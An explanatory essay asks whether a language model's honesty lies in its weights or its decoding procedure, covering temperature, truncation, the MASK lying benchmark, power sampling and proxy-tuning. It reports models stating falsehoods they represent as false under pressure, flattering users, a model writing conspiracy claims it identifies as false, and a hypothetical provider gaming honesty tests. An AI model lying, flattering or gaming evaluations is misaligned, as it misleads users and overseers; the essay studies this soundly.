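# Is honesty a property of model weights or of the decoding procedure?

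## What are weights, decoding and honesty?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Given any passage, the weights determine how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate rule, called the decoding procedure or decoder, selects which piece is output, and whoever runs the model can change this rule without changing the weights. With the same weights, a model can therefore give a true answer to a question on one occasion and a false answer on another.

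Developers publish honesty scores for "the model", by which they usually mean the weights, but behavioural tests measure text, which the weights and decoder produce together. A score should carry over to other decoding settings if it reflects the weights, but it holds only for the tested settings if it depends heavily on the decoder. Telling these cases apart requires a clear boundary between the weights and the decoder, and a definition of honesty that is distinct from factual accuracy.

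### How a model writes text

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). To write one token, the network compresses the text so far, called the context, into a single vector, which is a list of some thousands of numbers. It then compares this vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison produces a raw score, called the token's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that every token has a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one.

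The decoder now picks a token and appends it to the context, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The loop ends when the decoder picks a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. An odd choice early in an answer therefore affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

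The network outputs the full set of probabilities at each step, and Aboulalaâ warns against the common description of this output as a prediction of the "next best word". A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is correct, because the objective of predicting text makes no reference to the world outside the text.

The simplest way to alter the probabilities is to divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability becomes

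p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities come through unchanged. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after the words "The capital of Australia is" only three tokens are in play, with logits of 4 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne.

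| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Canberra has the highest probability in every row. Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their order, so it can make a wrong token more or less likely but can't make it the most likely one.

Four other rules come up throughout the literature:

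- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It involves no chance, and temperature makes no difference to it.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the ones with the highest total probability.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those.
- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. The set shrinks where the model is confident and grows where it is unsure.

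Top-k and top-p are both forms of truncation, which is useful because small chances of picking an implausible token add up. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens at the bottom of the list together have 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, a decoder that samples from the full list is then almost certain to pick at least one of them, and the model has to continue from there. Truncation prevents this, but it does not specifically target false tokens. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 removes Melbourne but keeps Sydney and slightly increases its share.

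### Four kinds of intervention

Temperature and truncation are the oldest of the many ways now available to influence a model after training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts these methods into prompting, manipulating the model's internal states, and decoding proper, meaning procedures that turn the model's output distributions into sequences of tokens. A slightly different division, by what each method acts on, is more useful for questions about honesty.

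- Choosing tokens. Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation use only the model's own probabilities and respect their order. Beam search also belongs here, although it compares stretches of text and can pass over the top token at a given step.
- Changing logits. Some methods bring in a second set of scores and combine it with the first. Contrastive decoding, the main example, favours tokens that a stronger distribution prefers over a weaker one. Unlike temperature, this can change which token comes first.
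- Changing activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way from context to logits. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to them while the model is writing.
- Choosing among whole answers. The decoder writes several complete answers, and a vote or a scoring rule selects one.

Activation steering is hard to place in any scheme that separates weights from decoding. It resembles decoding because it doesn't change the stored weights, but it acts before the model computes the probabilities, whereas a decoder in the strict sense receives only the finished probabilities. Wang and colleagues keep it separate from decoding for much the same reason.

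Prompts and the length of the reasoning that many recent models write before answering also affect the output at run time, but neither is decoding in the narrow sense. A prompt is part of the context, and each reasoning token joins the context once the decoder picks it. Both change the input from which the weights compute probabilities, while the rule for turning those probabilities into tokens can stay the same.

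### Three ways to get a capital wrong

Truthfulness, which benchmarks such as TruthfulQA measure, is how closely a model's statements match the facts. Honesty is how closely they match what the model itself represents as true. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the answer is untruthful whatever caused the error, but whether it is dishonest depends on which city the model represents as the capital.

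The model may have learned the wrong answer. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital however the question is put, whether in a quiz or in travel advice, it is untruthful on this point but honest. A different model might answer "Canberra" to a neutral question but "Sydney" to a user who writes that they have always taught their pupils it was Sydney and would like to hear that they were right. This second model has the right answer available but gives a different one because of who is asking, which is dishonest. It is also deceptive, in the sense that its output leads someone to a false belief in a way that serves a goal, here the user's approval.

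In the remaining case, nobody has applied any pressure, the weights favour Canberra by 70 to 26, as in the table, and the random draw lands on Sydney. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard philosophical definition of lying, in which the speaker makes a statement that it believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it as true. The draw arguably satisfies half of the first condition, since the statement conflicts with what the model would usually say. It fits the second condition poorly, because Sydney was selected by a random number, which Aboulalaâ describes as "a plain uniform variable carrying no information about language". The number carries no information about the listener either, so with the same probabilities the draw would land on Sydney just as often for a user hoping to hear Canberra. The result is false, and possibly harmful to someone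 booking a flight, but it is hardly a lie.

This does not excuse every false answer, for two reasons. First, the 26% chance of "Sydney" came from the weights, and if it rises to 80% whenever a user seems to want that answer, the rise also comes from the weights. Each "Sydney" is still sampled, but the pattern is dishonest. A single answer can't reveal this pattern, so we have to compare how often the answer appears with and without the pressure. Second, a slip stays in the context, and the model may go on to correct it or invent reasons for it. Inventing a defence of a claim the model would otherwise reject is much closer to lying than the slip was.

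Calibration is a separate property: the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. That confidence may be a probability the model assigns or one it states in words. Expected calibration error is a common summary of the mismatch. A model that gives answers with 70% confidence and is right on 70% of them is well calibrated, although it is wrong on the other 30%. The ignorant model could say "probably Sydney, but I am not sure" and be honest and well calibrated while naming the wrong city.

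Not all developers distinguish lying from deception. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures "deception" as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements that it intends others to take as true, which is a definition of lying. Deception is broader, because a speaker can also mislead people with true statements or by leaving things out.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

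xAI's figure comes from MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in March 2025. It is meant to distinguish a model that says something false out of ignorance from one that knows better. Ren and colleagues argue that earlier "honesty" tests mostly measured accuracy, so a model could appear more honest simply by knowing more.

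MASK contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public and 500 held back to detect models fitted to the public ones. Each example has a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. Most examples also have neutral questions about the same fact. The pressure takes six forms. In some prompts, the situation makes a well-known fact inconvenient. In others, the model has private information and a motive to misreport it, or is asked to stand by a falsehood it has already produced. The rest are requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

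The test checks whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. To find the belief, the testers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the first. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief on the point. They give the pressure prompt once. A second language model then extracts the position each response takes on the proposition, and a program compares the pressured statement with the belief and counts a mismatch as a lie. Comparing the belief with the true answer gives a separate accuracy score. The testers skip the belief questions when the prompt itself supplies the facts.

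"Belief" here means an answer that stays consistent when the model is not under pressure. Whether language models believe things in a fuller sense is disputed, but the test does not depend on the answer. Some evidence suggests that the test captures more than inconsistency. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its answer matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases. A manual check of 150 examples agreed with the automatic scoring in 86.4% of cases. This agreement is decent, but it leaves enough error that small differences between models should not be taken very seriously.

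The procedure protects against sampling errors only in the neutral answers. An error in one of the three neutral answers leads to a verdict of "no belief", which does not count as a lie, whereas an error in the single pressured answer does count as one. When the testers ran each pressure prompt ten times and recorded whether the model lied at least once, GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%.

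In the original results for 30 models, no model gave an explicitly honest answer even half of the time. Across 27 of the models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second figure needs some care. The headline score is the share of examples without a lie, and evasive answers and missing beliefs both count as examples without a lie. Ignorance therefore helps. In the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* a reader raised this problem and preferred a score that sets honest answers against lies alone. Applied to the published figures, such a score changes the picture considerably:

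| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Headline score | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 51% |

Of these models, a very small one with almost no knowledge has the highest headline score for honesty. When Ren and colleagues excluded the missing beliefs, the negative link between model size and honesty weakened but did not disappear.

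Prompts and reasoning both affect the score, though not reliably. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised it by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. On Scale Labs' public *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3 without extended reasoning and 82.1 with it. OpenAI's o3-mini does not improve with more reasoning effort, scoring 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8 at low, medium and high settings, with differences within the margin of error.

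Scores on that leaderboard range from about 42 to 96, and the best recent models are near the top. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 90.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate for Mythos 5.1 than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traces the fall to system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, which make Mythos 5.1 more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identifies the claim as false, and it complies partly because it judges the request to be "low-harm". Ignorance therefore cannot explain those answers, and an unlucky draw is not a plausible explanation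 either.

It is less clear that all of them are lies. MASK assumes an intent to mislead from how its prompts are written and does not check for it in each answer, so it can mark a model that is openly playing a part as lying. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) uses a regraded version, MASK-Rectified, that excludes obvious role-play. It reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, which the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* contrasts with xAI's own limit of 50%. The drop from 71.9% to 1.90% does not show how much honesty improved, because the grading changed as well as the model. Some of the conspiracy texts from Mythos 5.1 might also not count as lies under xAI's rule, if a reader could tell that the model was playing a role.

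## What would make honesty a property of the weights?

Every statement needs both weights and a decoder, so asking which of the two produces honest output has a trivial answer: both. Three narrower questions are more useful, because experiments can answer them:

- Variation: does honesty change more when someone swaps the decoder, or when they swap the weights?
- Information: does the decoder contribute anything about the truth that the weights lack?
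- Robustness: does the model stay honest under every ordinary decoder, including the least favourable one?

Let the honesty rate H(w, d) be the share of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts that do not contradict its own belief, given weights w and decoder d. Variation is how much H changes when w or d changes. Robustness is the lowest value of H over a class of decoders. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

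### Swapping weights and swapping decoders

Suppose a developer runs the same honesty test on two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), testing each at two temperatures. The figures below are invented.

| Honesty rate (invented) | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 94% | 90% |
| Checkpoint B | 62% | 54% |

Swapping the checkpoint changes the score by 32 or 36 points, while adjusting the temperature changes it by 4 or 8. Honesty here depends mostly on the weights, and a test at either temperature would rank the checkpoints correctly.

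Now suppose that checkpoint B had scored 92% at the lower temperature. The two checkpoints would score almost the same at T = 0.2 and differ by 36 points at T = 1. Lowering the temperature would greatly improve B's score but barely change A's, because B's weights put a lot of probability on dishonest answers and the low temperature keeps those answers from appearing. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of temperature depends on the weights here. There is then no single correct way to divide the credit between weights and decoder.

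The result also depends on which models and decoding settings are compared. Including a temperature of 5, at which most models write gibberish, would exaggerate the decoder's effect, and including an untrained network would exaggerate the effect of the weights. The comparison is only informative if people would plausibly use every model and setting in it.

There is good evidence that the weights affect honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which scores honesty much as MASK does, reports substantial differences between models of similar size and attributes them to architecture, pretraining data and alignment methods. But comparing models answers only half of the question about variation, because it doesn't show how much each model's score would change with a different decoder.

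### What a decoder can add

A decoder that ignored the model's probabilities and copied its answers from an encyclopaedia would make any model truthful, even one with random weights. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model would always answer "Canberra". With a decoder that always wrote "Sydney", it would be wrong whatever its weights. If every conceivable rule counts as a decoder, the weights don't determine whether the output is true, so the question only makes sense for a restricted class of decoders.

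We can reasonably require that an ordinary decoder receive only the model's own probabilities and random numbers that carry no information about the question. Greedy decoding, beam search, temperature and truncation all meet this requirement, but a system that retrieves web pages does not. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain abilities such as retrieval. That may well be right, but the beliefs would then belong to the whole system rather than to the weights.

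The data-processing inequality in information theory states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. An ordinary decoder's output therefore cannot carry more information about the truth than the model's probabilities do. But changing the decoder can still raise accuracy a great deal. Tomihari and Sato (2026) found this on 500 competition mathematics problems in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*.

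Tomihari and Sato compared ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, and power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (here the fourth) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the distribution one token at a time, regardless of what follows. Suppose two opening tokens each have a probability of 50%, and the first leads to a single certain continuation while the second leads to ten equally likely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, both tokens stay at 50%, but squaring the probabilities of the complete answers raises the first token to 91%. Exact power sampling is infeasible for long texts, so they approximated it by repeatedly proposing changes to a draft and accepting or rejecting them.

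| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0% | not reported | 0% |
| Base model | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Base model after training on power-sampled answers | 64.3% | 72.2% | not reported |

Power sampling raised the base model's score by 20 points but didn't improve the score with random weights. Tomihari and Sato adopt an explanation from earlier work that such gains are computational rather than statistical, meaning that the model could already produce the right answer and the decoder made it easier to sample.

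They also derive when sharpening helps. If α is the power, then

d/dα E[score] = Cov(score, log-probability of the answer)

where the average and the covariance are over answers drawn from the sharpened distribution. With correctness as the score, accuracy rises with α on questions where likelier answers are more often right, and falls where a popular misconception is likelier than the truth. The identity holds for any score, so agreement with the model's own belief can take the place of correctness. If a pressure prompt makes the lie likelier than the honest answer, sharpening produces more lies. The decoder sets the degree of sharpening, but the weights determine whether it helps or hurts.

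More recent work supports the view that these decoders extract what is already in the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that power sampling from an untuned base model matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. A much simpler procedure, which periodically keeps the most likely partial answers and copies them, reproduced most of the gain. When they trained a model to match the power distribution more faithfully, the improvements were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. The gain seems to come from finding answers to which the base model already assigns high probability.

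### The least favourable decoder

A workable robustness requirement is a minimum honesty rate, say 90%, at every decoding setting in a stated class, such as temperatures from 0 to 1 with top-p between 0.9 and 1. The requirement can't be that a model never lies, because softmax gives every token some probability, so a decoder without truncation will eventually produce any given lie.

If the class contained only the two temperatures in the invented table, checkpoint A would just pass and checkpoint B would fail. B would fail even if it scored 92% at the lower temperature, because a checkpoint is judged by its worst setting. Judging this way avoids having to divide credit between weights and decoder when they interact. It also applies to dishonesty, so if a model lies under pressure at every ordinary setting, its dishonesty belongs to its weights as clearly as any honesty could.

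### Moving behaviour across the boundary

All three questions assume that it is clear where the weights end and the decoder begins. Temperature shows that this is partly a matter of bookkeeping. In its last step, the network multiplies its final vector h by a matrix W, the unembedding matrix, to get the logits z = Wh. Dividing the logits by T gives

z/T = (W/T)h

so a model with the matrix W/T, sampled at a temperature of 1, has exactly the same next-token probabilities in every context as the original model sampled at T. (Any constants added to the logits need the same division, and a model that also uses W to read its input needs a separate copy for output.) A developer could build in a temperature of 0.5 by doubling every number in one matrix. No user would notice a difference, and it would be strange to say that the edit had made the model more honest. T = 1 is therefore a convention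 and not a view of the weights without any decoder.

Activation steering can similarly cross the boundary, since adding a fixed vector at every step is equivalent to changing a bias term stored with the weights. Training can come close to reproducing truncation but can't match it exactly, because truncation gives some tokens a probability of zero, which no finite logits can do. Training can also reproduce much of the effect of a more elaborate decoder. The last row of the mathematics table shows the base model after Tomihari and Sato trained it on its own power-sampled answers to 500 other problems. At T = 1 it gained 13.5 points, about two thirds of the gain from power sampling.

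Preference training, which developers use to make models helpful and honest, has the same double character. In the usual version, a reward r(x, y) scores answer y to prompt x. Training seeks a high average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The best possible result is

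π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, separate this target from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning searches for weights that come close to π*. Decoding-time methods keep the old weights and change how the text is generated, most simply by discarding unwanted samples. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) likewise uses π* as a target at decoding time.

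The earlier example about Australia's capital illustrates the equivalence. At T = 1, the model gave Canberra 70.5%, Sydney 25.9% and Melbourne 3.5%. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is 2 for "Sydney", the answer the user hopes to hear, and 0 for the others. The formula multiplies Sydney's share by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, Sydney has 72%, Canberra 27% and Melbourne 1%.

Training could store these new probabilities in the weights. Alternatively, an operator could leave the weights alone and install a filter that keeps every "Sydney", keeps any other answer with a probability of 13.5%, and draws again after each rejection. The surviving answers have exactly the same 72–27–1 split, at a cost of about 2.8 draws each. Both systems flatter the user equally often, but in one of them the weights still favour Canberra. (With long answers and large rewards, rejections become so common that the operator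 has to settle for an approximation.)

### Decoders that imitate training

Researchers have built decoders that reproduce much of what fine-tuning does. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, start with a large base model and two versions of a small one, before and after tuning. At each step they compute

logits = large base + (small tuned − small base)

and decode from the result. The large model's weights never change. With Llama 2, they used 7-billion-parameter models to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model, and tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The base model's answers were true 60.0% of the time. Proxy-tuning raised this to 92.3%, which is higher than the 85.8% of Meta's directly tuned version. Across five evaluations of knowledge, reasoning and safety, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base and tuned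 models on average.

However, much of this truthfulness may come from the small tuned model. On its own, that model gave answers that were both true and informative 81.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the large base model and 85.1% for the combination. Proxy-tuning also seems to change the large model's manner more than its knowledge, since the words it promoted most on TruthfulQA typically occur in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". When Liu and colleagues multiplied the bracketed difference by a factor between 0.2 and 2, truthfulness kept rising with the factor, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, probably because stronger tuning makes the model decline more questions.

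*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives the same equation from the KL formula. Any tuned model equals its base model multiplied by the exponential of an implicit reward, log(π_tuned/π_ref). The method computes this reward from a small pair of models and applies it to a large base model, rescaling at each token because rescaling over all complete answers is intractable. One example asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours a place as the answer but does not identify which one, while the large base model favours the right city over the wrong one but puts much of its probability on his year of birth. Combining them gives the right city. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, the method achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy, as judged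 by GPT-4, that comes from replacing a small tuned model with a large one.

Liu and colleagues needed models with the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by combining the models' predictions for single bytes of text. It reports that a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

None of these is an ordinary decoder, because each brings in a second set of weights. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about news from after September 2021, when its training data reportedly ended. They trained a small Llama 2 model on news articles retrieved for those questions and used it to adjust GPT-3.5's probabilities, which raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This small gain came from articles that GPT-3.5 had not seen. It is therefore still useful to ask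 where information came from, even when the decoder includes weights of its own.

### A pattern of behaviour or a match with belief

The trained flatterer and the filtered one produce the same answers, so whether they are equally dishonest depends on what honesty is. One tradition treats honesty as a disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way. In Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue*, the philosopher Christian Miller says a virtue is "not a one-off action" and that an honest person has to be honest in the courtroom, at the bar and at home.

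Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. A trait measure scores a collection of prompts and answers, for example by the percentage of answers that are truthful. Repeated sampling gives a distribution of scores, and the model has a trait consistently to the extent that the scores stay close to one value. Because the definition refers only to behaviour, in the form of sampled answers, it describes the weights and decoder together and counts the two flatterers as equally dishonest. The experiments reveal little about the decoder's share, however, because Ward and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for beliefs and intentions and treated the models as deterministic, so the spread in those scores came from the choice of questions.

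We can still assign a disposition to the weights. A glass wrapped in packing foam is fragile even if it never breaks, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, an object does not seem to need to do anything in particular to have a disposition. Philosophers call the foam a mask. They call something a fink if it removes a disposition in exactly the circumstances that would normally reveal it. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* repeats David Lewis's example of a sorcerer who protects a fragile glass in this way. In the altered version of the invented table, the low temperature masks checkpoint B's dishonesty. A provider that lowered the temperature whenever a prompt resembled an honesty test would be acting as a fink.

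Philosophers usually hold that a mask must lie outside the object, so whether a low temperature masks a dishonest disposition depends on what the object is. For a file of weights that anyone can download and run at any temperature, a low temperature is surely an external mask. A chat service with a fixed low temperature would instead lack the disposition. But a developer can also build the temperature into the weights by rescaling the output matrix, and it is odd to think that this edit removes a disposition when every answer stays the same. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that masks can be internal to an object, in which case the edited weights could still have the disposition.

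The rival view compares each statement with an internal belief, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK. It fits the usual separation of honesty from truth, which *Honesty and the Truth* (Dougherty, 2024) describes and then challenges. This view seems to strengthen the case that honesty belongs to the weights, because the network finishes its calculation before the decoder picks a token, and that choice cannot change what the model represented as true at that moment. The filtered flatterer still represents Canberra as the capital. But the decoder helps determine the statement that is compared with the belief. Anyone who calls the weights themselves honest therefore has to consider what they make the model likely to say, which is again a disposition.

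The decoder can soon affect the belief too, because each sampled token becomes part of the context. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, the network stores vectors at every layer as it processes a token, and its later calculations retrieve information from them. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* how large the effect can be. They found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They fed the model a pre-written conversation in which it gradually claims spiritual powers. On questions related to that conversation, the direction reversed, so false answers registered as true and true ones as false. The model's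 accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. Another model had written the conversation, but the network processes a token the same way whether a user typed it, a researcher pasted it in or a decoder sampled it.

It is less clear that the model's beliefs changed. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped whenever the speaker changed. Plainly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think role-play is a better explanation than a change of belief. A single unlucky token will also usually have less effect than a whole conversation. Ward and colleagues found that ten earlier answers of varying truthfulness barely changed the average truthfulness of later ones, although GPT-4 became less consistent after untruthful examples.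 After longer runs of false answers, GPT-4 began to imitate them.

These results also bear on what holds the belief. Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates are the model as it runs in one conversation and two kinds of persona, rather than the weights in general. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and allows one character to continue across models with different weights, if their dispositions are similar enough. If beliefs belong to a conversation, the weights fix what the model would represent as true at each point in every possible conversation, and the decoder helps determine which of these takes place.

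## How much do temperature and truncation change how often a model is right?

For most current models, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changes factual accuracy by at most a few percentage points, while switching models can change it by fifty points or more. Most of the evidence comes from temperature sweeps, which keep the weights fixed and change the decoder. These sweeps mostly measure truthfulness, so they don't show whether sampling affects lying under pressure in the same way.

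Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models 1,094 questions about obscure facts, with no documents or web access to help. Each question has at least two verified answers because sources disagree, as they do on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer is complete if it gives every verified account and no wrong one. It fails if it gives none of them or includes an error. Pan and colleagues ran four models at temperatures of 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same. (A temperature of 0 is the usual name for greedy decoding, since nobody can divide by zero.)

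| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

None of the differences in complete answers was statistically significant, including those for the Qwen and GPT-OSS models, which reasoned before answering. Across the 32 models in the main test, by contrast, the share of complete answers ranged from 1.4% to 52.4%.

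Temperature matters slightly more when models answer from documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a study from the company Kamiwaza AI, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, overall accuracy typically differed by 2 points between a model's best and worst temperatures, and by more than 70 points between the best and worst models. Even changing the make of chip shifted accuracy by 0.6 points on average at a temperature of 0, more than any difference in complete answers in the table above.

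Roig also argues that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models, based on trap questions about things the documents never mention. In 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, one of the higher temperatures produced the fewest invented answers. But three of the four temperatures tested were above 0, so one of them should have come first about 75% of the time if temperature had no effect. A temperature of 0 produced the fewest in the other 47%, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and it had the best overall accuracy in 60%.

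In other recent tests, changing the temperature also had little effect on most models' scores. In *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about images, average accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points between temperatures of 0 and 1 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, while the older GPT-4o got visibly worse. Grok 4.20 tended to give the same answer whatever the picture showed. A higher temperature made some of its answers more varied, but its accuracy stayed at chance, as expected when the variation comes from random sampling. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models' scores for answering from a given passage changed by no more than 0.02, but Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one of the datasets.

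### What a lower temperature can fix

Temperature can change individual answers even when average accuracy stays flat. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, each a single token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1.

| Answer | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

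Halving the temperature raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 78% if A is true, but lowers it from 30% to 20% if B is true. Greedy decoding always picks A, so it is always right in the first case and never right in the second, however often someone asks. As in the earlier example of Australia's capital, no temperature changes the ranking of the options at a given step.

Now suppose that a whole test consists of such questions, with A true in a share s of them and B true in the rest. Greedy decoding scores s. Sampling at a temperature of 1 scores

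0.6s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.3s

and the two are equal when s is 3/7, or about 43%. Greedy decoding wins on tests where the model's favourite answer is true more often than that, and sampling wins on tests where misconceptions dominate. At the break-even point a temperature sweep would show no effect at all, although sampling would have changed 40% of the answers.

The flat results of Pan and colleagues could come from this kind of cancellation. They could also come from models that put nearly all their probability on one answer, so sampling again usually repeats the same error. Total scores can't distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters to a person who asks a question only once.

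*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect question by question. It tested four open models on coding, mathematics and puzzles about what one character thinks another believes, typically drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every question, the model either succeeded at a temperature of 0 and became less reliable as the temperature rose, or failed at 0, improved up to some positive temperature and then declined. On some questions of the second kind, accuracy peaked barely above 0, which suggests that the right answer was only slightly less likely than the wrong one and a little randomness was enough to produce it.

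As temperature rises, B's chance in the three-answer example levels off at about a third. With a real vocabulary it eventually falls, because tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens take probability from both A and B at high temperatures. Orly and colleagues did not test factual recall, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the question is about.

### When heat breaks a model

Some models become much less accurate at temperatures above 1. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off, on school mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

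In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. Such output is useless, but gibberish is not a false statement or a lie. An evaluator who sees only the accuracy score could easily mistake this collapse for a loss of truthfulness.

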